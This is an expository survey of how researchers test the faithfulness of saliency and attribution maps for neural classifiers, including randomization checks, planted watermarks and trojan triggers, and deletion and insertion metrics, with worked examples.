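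That accounts for scrambled top layers, but not for networks in which every layer is random. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why maps from those networks still resemble the picture. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights, seen as an arrow, lean towards the input. An ordinary gradient adds up the arrows of the active units, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, and in a random network they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation discards the arrows with minus signs. The rest all lean towards the input, so their sideways parts average out and their sum is close to the input itself. Zheng and colleagues proved this for random networks with one hidden layer and many units, and argue that the same alignment builds up through the layers of deeper networks.

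They conclude that such maps show the input information a network uses, not a score for each input. That may be a helpful way to read a map from a trained network. But a random network's map also reproduces the picture, so they have in effect conceded that such maps don't show which pixels mattered.

### Whether the pictures decide the result

The digit is the only thing to highlight in an MNIST image. A map from a trained network should highlight it, and a map from a random network may well do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similarity between the two maps is therefore weak evidence about the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter compares. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the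 middle.

They designed tasks in which a trained and a random network ought to have different maps:

- Half of the MNIST images lost their bottom half, and the network had to say whether an image was complete.
- Digits shared the picture with a rectangle, a circle or nothing. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99% accuracy.
- Two small photographs stood side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only objects from the espresso's group counted for the label. A ResNet-18 network reached about 77%.

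In all of these tests, guided backpropagation produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso pair, the random network's maps highlighted both halves, while the trained network's maps highlighted only the espresso. Plain gradients did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in them to prefer either method.

Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because the dependence can be too weak to see on an ordinary picture with one central object, and a doctor with a bone X-ray has only that kind of picture to work from. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should use a model-independent method to explain a model. But they object that almost any method can meet this requirement on a suitable task, so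 it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

### Which layers to scramble first

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in tests that scramble a network's weights, but beat gradients and Integrated Gradients in tests that cover highlighted regions of the image and measure how the output changes. These results came from three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They attribute the conflict to the weight test.

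A faithful map may change little when a network's weights are scrambled. If scrambling starts at the top, the lower layers still work as trained. When those layers ignore the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can respond to it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after scrambling. Strong signals also survive scrambling. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights in the next layer give the weaker group the larger positive total at most about 3% of the time. In networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections also carry signals past a layer unchanged. Scrambling one late layer of ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, so a map that hardly changed was accurate.

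This is a good argument against requiring a large change in the map after every step. It is weaker at the end of the cascade, when no trained layer remains, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps did not change even then.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, scrambled the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in the reverse order, starting near the input. Accuracy fell to chance after the first scrambled layer in either order, but the maps changed faster when scrambling began near the input. This was true even of guided backpropagation and a version of LRP that had seemed almost unaffected. How badly a method fails the test therefore depends partly on which end of the network the scrambling starts from.

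### Noise gets the best marks

The other objection from Binder and colleagues concerns the measures of similarity. For two patches A and B,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average score in a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are independent noise, σ_AB is about zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. In this test a low similarity counts as good, so a method that ignores the network and prints random dots does about as well as possible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, and part of their good result may come from that.

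Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model does. They recommend a yes-or-no test of whether scrambling the model changes the map at all, and advise against ranking methods by how much their maps change.

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the measurement instead. Their Smooth variant averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the scrambled one. Averaging reduces the noise, and gradient methods lost part of their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. These reductions are small, so either noise explains only part of the gap or averaging leaves much of the noise in place. Hedström and colleagues also admit that noise may be a real property of a method, which a fair test should not remove.

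Their Efficient variant doesn't compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after complete randomization:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

The measure is based on the idea that a map should become more disordered when the network is randomized. A map of pure noise is equally disordered before and after, so it scores about zero and loses its unfair advantage. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. In some settings, however, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP scored slightly lower than the noise map, and it is hard to accept that these methods are worse than noise.

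No method consistently performed best across the networks and datasets. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten pass the yes-or-no test, including guided backpropagation, the best-known failure of 2018. Whether a method passes depends on how much change the test requires, and nobody has found a principled threshold.

### Text and other kinds of model

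In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the weight test on BERT, an early language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used Integrated Gradients with and without its multiplier, the difference between input and baseline.

On images, maps without the multiplier looked random from the third scrambled layer on, while maps with it still showed the picture and had about twice the SSIM. On text, both versions changed immediately, and their similarity to the original maps fell to about zero.

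Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain this by how language models represent words. A picture has one visible brightness per pixel, but BERT turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. Integrated Gradients scores every number, and the software adds these scores to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores partly cancel, and the list has no visible shape that could show through in the map.

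The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because the image experiment used SSIM while the text experiment used a cosine similarity that keeps the signs. Rank correlation for the image maps also dropped to near zero after the first layer was scrambled, with or without the multiplier. The researchers used about ten examples of each kind. It is fair to conclude that word scores don't reproduce the input the way heatmaps do, but one small classifier from 2021 is weak evidence about present-day language models.

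Even among image models, the result varies with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same attribution method to several networks that draw boxes around objects, and the method's maps failed the weight test for one of them. A pass or failure therefore applies to a particular combination of method, network and task.

### When the map should stay the same

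A network's output can stay the same while its input changes form. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits in which black is 0 and white is 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white 0, and made a second network that corrects for this. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. If m is the shift, the new bias is b − w·m, and

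w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The two networks are identical after this step, so they give the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' maps should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps passed because both methods work from the weights, which the two networks share. Gradient times input failed because it also multiplies by the pixel values. If the gradient at a pixel is 2, the score of a white pixel goes from 2 in the first network to 0 in the second, and the score of a black pixel goes from 0 to −2. The scores move from the digit to the background, although nothing about the decision has changed.

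Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros, which means black in one network and white in the other. In the next experiment, the shift varied from pixel to pixel in a checkered pattern, and that pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline tested. These failures come more from the baseline than from the method. If the baseline x′ shifts together with the image, (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, so the map can't change. But a user can only make that correction if they know about the shift.

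Kindermans and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They chose a shift to make the gradient times input map show a cat over a digit. Since the gradient g stays the same, finding the shift m only requires solving gᵢ(xᵢ + mᵢ) = sᵢ, where s is the drawing. This requires control over both the network and the preparation of its inputs, so the risk comes from a supplier with something to hide rather than an ordinary user.

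Guided backpropagation thus passes this test although it failed the one with random weights, and a map that is always blank would do the same. Neither kind of test is enough by itself, because a map of noise would pass the one with random weights.

### Tiny changes to the picture

An attacker may be able to manipulate a map without changing the network. According to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that nearly imperceptible changes to the image are enough. Such attacks aim to change the map but not the prediction.

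The function max(x₁, x₂), which many image networks use in pooling layers, shows how a tiny change in the input can alter the map without changing the output. At (1, 1.001) the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (0, 1), so all the credit goes to x₂. At (1.001, 1) the output is the same, but the gradient is (1, 0). Changing each input by 0.001 therefore moves all the credit to x₁. With the smoother function log(e^x₁ + e^x₂), the credit barely changes, because the gradient is about (0.4998, 0.5002) at the first point and (0.5002, 0.4998) at the second.

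Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend using smoother replacements of this sort in the network. They found that the maps then predicted more accurately how the output responds to small changes in the input. However, the smoothed network computes a different function, so its map explains that function rather than the original.

In the example with the maximum, both gradients correctly describe the function at their respective points, and the abrupt switch between them is a property of the function. A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that either map is unfaithful, but it does show that a map can be true of one image and not of another that looks the same. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the map to justify a decision.

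### What a pass is worth

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Randomizing the weights changed the maps considerably, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

The test can't support that conclusion, because a method can pass it with maps that highlight the wrong side of the picture. If we flip all the maps of any passing method from left to right, the maps for the trained and random networks still differ exactly as much as before. Flipping both maps doesn't change their rank correlation or entropy. The flipped method also passes the input-shift test whenever the original does.

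Passing the test shows only that the method's maps depend on the model. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) therefore calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

All these tests compare at least two maps, so someone with only one map cannot run them. Someone who also has the network can quickly make a second map by scrambling the weights and explaining the same image again. If the two maps look alike, the first, as displayed, shows nothing about what the network learned, however sensible it looks. If they differ, the first map may still be wrong, and checking it requires a case where the experimenter knows what the network relied on.

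## Tests with a planted feature or defect

Nobody knows what an ordinary network trained on ordinary photographs relied on. Researchers therefore build the data or the network themselves, so that they know in advance what a faithful map must show.

A watermark added to the training images can test a map only if we know whether the network uses it. Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Most of the stamped images show cancer, so a network could learn to use the stamp or the tumours to detect it. If a map doesn't highlight the stamp, either the map is wrong or the network doesn't use the stamp.

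### Making the old labels worthless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They closed the loophole by keeping each image's label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. Then they altered every image whose new label was positive, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so a network that labels 95% of unseen images correctly must be using the alteration.

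They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on two bird species that are easy to confuse and on one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred surroundings, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. About 70% of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%, and the main analysis covers only those. For each map, they computed the share of the attribution inside the planted region R:

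share = Σ_{i in R} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. R includes every pixel that the alteration could have changed, even in images without it. A network can conclude "no watermark" from an empty corner, and a map that highlights the empty corner is then correct.

The share of attribution inside the region should be close to 100%, however small the region is. A map that spreads its scores evenly gets a share equal to the fraction of the image the region covers. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions covering 40% of the image. That is clearly better than the 40% an even spread would get, but it still leaves almost a third of the attribution on pixels that didn't help predict the label.

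The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think the network detects watermarks and outputs the negative class by default when it detects none. A method such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily add one. A map for "no cancer" may therefore be less informative than a map for "cancer" from the same network and method.

The share should also rise during training, as the network comes to rely on the planted feature. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. No method reliably picked out the fainter alterations, which a person is most likely to miss without help.

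A share of 100% is a strict target because other pixels may still move the class score a little, even when high accuracy limits how often they change the decision. A faithful map of the score would show those effects. Zhou and colleagues reply that such distractions explain at most 5% of errors, and that users mainly need to know where the accuracy comes from. This reply is more convincing when the share falls far below 100% than when it falls just short.

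They ran a similar test on text, using attention weights, which some language models use to combine words and which people often read as attributions. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used these words. Yet the words received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. The network was a small recurrent one, so the result is weak evidence about present-day language models, but it shows that a network can get high accuracy from a handful of words while giving them almost no extra attention.

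### Cells that cannot affect the score

A test can also include regions that a map must not highlight. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an older test that puts four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and computes the map for one class. The localization score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, so an evenly spread map scores 0.25.

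The older test is flawed because the network sees the whole grid. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed, and a map that highlights both may be faithful. Rao and colleagues therefore passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own classifier. The score for the top-left cell then can't depend on the other cells, so any attribution to them is an error. They also put a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not it affected the score.

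The tests used VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect, but this was easy to achieve because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class because its weight αₖ for a visual pattern is the same wherever the pattern occurs. If floppy ears in the first cell raise the score, Grad-CAM also highlights floppy ears in the fourth cell.

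In the older grid test, Grad-CAM did much better than Integrated Gradients, whose pixel scores were nearly as likely to be positive outside the right cell as inside it. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, while Integrated Gradients explains all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods at the final layer, the methods localized about equally well, and Grad-CAM did badly when applied at early layers.

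Blurring also helped. On VGG-11, heavily blurred pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps scored better than Grad-CAM maps from the final layer. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the pixel scores must already have contained the regional pattern, obscured by noise. Someone who prefers a tidy Grad-CAM map to a speckled pixel map may therefore be responding to the layer and the amount of smoothing rather than to a difference in faithfulness.

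Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether the attribution inside the right cell is correct. A map that highlights only the grass beside the dog in that cell gets a perfect score.

### A trigger, an edge detector and a blank map

A trojan is a fault deliberately trained into a network so that a particular trigger in the input causes a particular wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test methods for finding faults. One of their triggers, a patch with a smiley emoji, made a ResNet-50 network label 95.8% of images containing it "bullfrog".

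Casper and colleagues made maps of 100 images with such patches, using 16 attribution methods on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere, and used an edge detector as a control. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, beat it modestly on average. The test suits occlusion, which covers one compact area at a time, and the researchers warn that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

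An earlier version of the analysis gave different results. It used the average L1 distance, the mean absolute difference between the map and the mask over all pixels, and added a blank map of zeros as a second control. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion almost always lost to the blank map.

Losing to a map with no information in it sounds damning, but the arithmetic shows why it happens so easily. In a 224 × 224 image, a 64 × 64 patch covers about 8% of the pixels. Compare three imaginary maps:

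| Map | Average L1 distance (lower is better) | Correlation with the mask (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.082 | Undefined |
| One pixel of the patch at 1, all others at 0 | Just under 0.082 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 on the patch, 0.1 everywhere else | 0.133 | 1 |

The third map has the worst distance, even though anyone could use it to find the patch. Its small scores over the other 92% of the image add more to its distance than missing the patch adds to the blank map's. This makes the blank map an unfair control. It is also too easy to beat, since a map needs only one bright pixel in the right place to do so.

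The control is still informative because it shows that these methods put a lot of attribution outside the patch, even though the patch determines the output. It also shows that a small distance may be meaningless, since a blank map gets one too. The mask may also be too strict, because a network might recognize the smiley by its eyes alone, and a faithful map would then highlight only the eyes.

### Defects in the training data

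In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of defect in small image classifiers. They trained one network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. It classified 97% of the bare backgrounds correctly, so it had learned to use them.

The maps emphasized the background, and their SSIM with a reference mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. But these scores depended heavily on the mask. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, scored 0.98 against a mask that took its brightness from the map of the bare background, and 0.075 against one that was uniformly bright outside the animal.

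Zhou and colleagues dispute that the background was the only correct answer. They trained a network on the same data and found that it could also classify the animals without their backgrounds. Cutting a dog out of the bamboo also leaves an outline that reveals the dog. A network like this may rely on either cue or both, and they scramble the labels to remove that ambiguity.

To test another defect, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared the map for a mislabelled training image with the map for the same image from a network that had learned its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

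This doesn't prove the maps unfaithful. A network that has learned to label a certain dog a bird may still rely on the dog's pixels, just as VGG-16 relied on the octopus's pixels when it labeled the octopus an eel. The defective network had also failed to learn some of its training labels, and where it hadn't learned a flipped label, there was no defect for the map to show. But the maps showed hardly any of the visible difference that a person checking labels needs.

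They also found that a picture of clothing could produce a similar-looking map in a network trained on entirely different images. For Integrated Gradients, the maps from a clothing classifier and an ImageNet classifier looked alike, with a similarity of 0.67, but there was almost no correlation between how they ranked the pixels by importance (rank correlation of about zero).

Adebayo and colleagues studied how people interpret such maps by asking 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. The participants saw images, predicted labels and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. They rejected the network trained on flipped labels, mostly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong. Its median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the attribution method. They rejected the network with a scrambled top layer for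 the same reason and rarely mentioned the maps.

With the network that relied on backgrounds, most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Median ratings fell to 2 or 3, compared with 3 or 4 for the normal network. The maps therefore did raise doubts, but some participants still recommended the network that relied on backgrounds. People can also recognize a wrong label when the task is identifying dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues don't know what participants would do if they couldn't, which is when a map would be most useful.

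### Signals that nobody mentioned

In all these tests, the experimenter knows where to look, which makes the maps easier to judge. Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, got a more positive result after adding a ball to every training photograph of a cat. Removing the ball from new images cut the accuracy of one network from 99% to 74%. The share of attribution on the cat was 0.7–0.9 in networks trained without balls and 0.2–0.5 in networks trained with them, while the share on the ball rose from at most 0.1 to 0.3–0.8. All four methods they tried, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, showed this shift. But they knew in advance to check the ball, and they had an unbiased network for comparison.

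In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users detect a spurious signal they do not already know about. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. They called a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

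The table gives the average SSIM for hand X-rays, where the network's task was to estimate the child's age group and the signal was the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged image: map against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged image: map against a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
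| Untagged image: spurious network's map against normal network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The second row weakens the encouraging result in the first, because the maps resembled a mask of the tag even when the network's predictions did not depend on the tag. A user who sees a bright tag could therefore easily raise a false alarm. The tag may still have changed the class score slightly, and a nonzero Integrated Gradients score proves only that.

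Both rows need caution. The SSIM formula gives two blank patches a similarity of 1, so a completely blank map would score well against a mask that is black except for a small tag. Adebayo and colleagues used random noise as the baseline, and it scores almost zero, which makes 0.65 look more impressive than it is.

The third row covers the case in which the user has only images without the tag. A high value, as with guided backpropagation, means that the spurious network's maps resemble a normal network's. The other methods had low values, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity, so their maps did change. But those maps could not highlight a tag that wasn't in the image, and a user would need a normal network for comparison to notice the change. Even then, the difference might not indicate a defect, because two sound networks that started from different random weights may also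 have different maps.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, suggesting that some explanations may reveal an unknown signal when one compares spurious networks with normal ones. This would help a researcher choose a method, but not someone who has only the suspect network.

None of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested reliably detected that a network was using the background blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no obvious outline, and a person who sees the background highlighted in a map can't tell whether the network used its blurriness or its content.

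They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned some participants that the network might rely on a spurious signal. Among those not warned, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 out of 5 and the normal one a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps may have made people slightly more careful, but no method led unwarned participants to clearly reject the spurious network.

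Among those who had been warned, SmoothGrad users still gave the spurious network a 3. Only users of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chose in advance, rejected it, with a median of 2. Adebayo and colleagues therefore give advice only for confirming a suspicion. To test whether a network relies on a visible tag, they suggest making maps of images that contain the tag, for the class that goes with it.

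### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks differ in whether they rely on known data alone or also require a known model. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with models whose weights the researchers set by hand. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so attributions that are correct for the data may misidentify the features a trained network uses.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) instead computes the correct attributions from the formula that produced the labels. One of its datasets has 20 features, 15 of them pure noise. The maps, however, come from a trained network that got about 8% of this dataset's test examples wrong, so its function clearly differed from the formula. The benchmark scores only the examples that the network got right, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a network can reach the right label in a different way from the formula.

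*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Because the scenes don't predict the shape, the benchmark counts any attribution to them as an error. This assumes that the network doesn't use the scenes, which is reasonable if the network is accurate but not guaranteed.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead measured what the network relied on. They extended FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. The reference score for each part is the fall in the network's output when that part is removed. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an unfamiliar kind of input.

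They tested nine methods on silhouettes of the birds, on curves that trace the birds' outlines and on tables of numbers. No method was consistently close to the reference:

- On the silhouettes, the overlap between map and reference was between 0.29 and 0.38 for every method, where 1 would be perfect. LIME had the lowest overlap but was the best by another measure, which rewards a method for telling important regions from unimportant ones.
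- On the outline curves, RISE, which hides random parts of the input many times, had the highest overlap, at 0.52. KernelSHAP's was 0.007.
- On the tables, the plain gradient reached 0.98, while Integrated Gradients reached only 0.64.

The last result follows largely from how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the reference. For tabular data, they lowered a feature by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients instead accumulates gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. For the birds, the reference is occlusion applied to whole parts, so it also fails to show that two parts matter when either would be enough. Researchers who know precisely what a network does still have to choose what a map should measure.

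Other recent tests vary how often the planted feature appears. For *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in training images. As the patch became more common, networks mistook more patched ships for dogs, and a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a similar test of methods that score concepts instead of pixels. As a shortcut becomes more reliable, a network needs the real concepts less, so their scores should fall. One existing method failed this test on photographs of faces, where the real concepts' scores rose sharply when the shortcut was always present.

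### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features are usually small, visible and decisive. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn trojans as particularly strong associations. They also built more natural trojans by relabelling photographs that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. Those triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the patches. The comparison of 16 attribution methods used only the patches, so it doesn't show how well the methods would find a natural feature that affects only some decisions.

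People can't see some natural shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives the example of chest X-rays, from which a network can predict a patient's sex although people can't see what it uses. Looking at maps one by one relies on a person recognizing the shortcut. The paper's method instead ranks image regions over a whole dataset and compares the rankings of three models, one of which is trained to predict the sensitive attribute.

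Even a visible shortcut, such as a watermark, may not appear in every map. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) cites work showing that explanations can miss a shortcut in some images even though the network consistently uses it. A single map that doesn't highlight a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores watermarks.

Failures in these tests probably generalize to natural features better than successes do. A method that can't find a watermark when the watermark alone determines the network's output is unlikely to find a subtler cue that competes with genuine ones. This doesn't apply to failures caused by an unusual set-up, such as random labels or a reference that measures something different from what the method measures. Success on a bright patch is much weaker evidence that a method can find blur, texture or the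 shape of a bone. The tests are also limited by the networks they use, since even the silhouette test of 2026 used ResNet-50, a design about a decade old.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using image generators to plant more realistic features. They also recommend that before developers analyse the real network, they train another that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. A hospital worried about timestamps could do this with its own X-rays. The test would show whether the method can find timestamps in such images, but it would not cover shortcuts that nobody at the hospital has thought of.

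## Tests that remove highlighted features and check whether the output changes

A hospital that buys a finished network can test a map by removing the pixels the map highlights and running the network again. If the network relied on those pixels, its output should fall. This test works on any network and any picture. It doesn't require a known answer to compare the map with, or planting features in the training data, which the hospital can't do.

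### Removing features in order

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a score. They divided each picture into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the squares by the map's scores. Then they filled the top square with random colours, recorded the class score S, did the same to the next square, and continued through L squares. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the score:

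AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [S(x) − S(x with the top k squares scrambled)]

They averaged this over all the images in a dataset. A higher AOPC is better, because it means that the score fell early.

Two related measures, deletion and insertion, continue until every pixel has changed. Deletion replaces the pixels, highest-ranked first, with those of a reference image, which may be black, blurred or a single average colour. Insertion starts from the reference image and restores the original pixels in the same order. With N features:

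deletion = [1/(N + 1)] · Σₖ₌₀ᴺ S(x with the top k features removed)

insertion = [1/(N + 1)] · Σₖ₌₀ᴺ S(reference with the top k features restored)

A good map has low deletion and high insertion. Suppose four features add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a model's output, and a removed feature adds nothing:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Mean | Outputs during insertion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 6.0 |
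| Smallest first | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6.0 | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 4.0 |

The AOPC is 10 minus the deletion mean, so it is 6.0 for the first order and 4.0 for the second. No order has a higher AOPC than largest first.

All three measures use only the order of the scores. A map with the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 does as well as one with 100, 3, 2 and 1, although the second grossly exaggerates the first feature's importance. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this by training a separate network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion for a given classifier. A good score on those two measures then shows mainly that the training worked, so independent evidence about such maps has to come from another test.

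In the 2015 experiments, Samek and colleagues compared gradients, LRP and deconvolution, a relative of guided backpropagation. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and scrambled 100 squares per image, about 16% of the picture. LRP, which members of the same team had developed, had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Gradient maps did worse than a random order on one scene dataset, but initially did better than random on another dataset with the same classifier. Samek and colleagues suggest that the first dataset was too different from the classifier's training images for gradients to be informative.

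They also found that AOPC rose along with accuracy while a small network was training, and proposed that heatmaps might help to judge a network without labels. A simpler explanation for the rise is that a trained network usually gives its chosen class a higher score than an untrained one does, so the score can fall further and AOPC can rise even if the maps are no better.

### When deletion and insertion disagree

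*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) scored four maps of one image for one network, EfficientNet-B0. Two of the maps came from variants of Integrated Gradients and two from relatives of Grad-CAM.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients | **0.01** | 0.58 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | **0.70** |
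| Grad-CAM++ | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Score-CAM | 0.17 | 0.56 |

Guided Integrated Gradients wins on deletion but comes third on insertion, where Blur Integrated Gradients wins.

The insertion and deletion tests can't disagree about which map is better in the four-feature model. The contributions of the removed and remaining features always add up to 10, so the insertion mean is 10 minus the deletion mean, and the same map must score best on both tests. If the tests disagree, either the features interact or the tests used different reference images. A common form of insertion starts from a blurred picture, while deletion often paints pixels black.

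Interaction alone is enough. Suppose a model outputs 6 if feature A or feature B is present, and adds 4 if feature C is present:

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Mean | Outputs during insertion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10, 10, 4, 0 | 6.0 | 0, 6, 6, 10 | 5.5 |
| A, C, B | 10, 10, 6, 0 | 6.5 | 0, 6, 10, 10 | 6.5 |
| C, A, B | 10, 6, 6, 0 | 5.5 | 0, 4, 10, 10 | 6.0 |

The order A, C, B scores best on insertion and worst on deletion. Removing C first improves the deletion score because C is the only feature without a substitute. Restoring A first and C second improves the insertion score because B adds nothing once A is there. A ranking does well on deletion if it starts with the features that the output can't do without, and on insertion if it starts with a small set that is enough to produce the output, so a single ranking can't always do well on both.

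### Inputs the network has never seen

The toy models have a well-defined output when features are missing, but a real network is trained on whole photographs. A photograph with parts blacked out or replaced with coloured noise is unlike anything in its training data. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network relied on, or it may be the strangeness of the altered image. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that a network can mistake the blacked-out pixels for an additional object.

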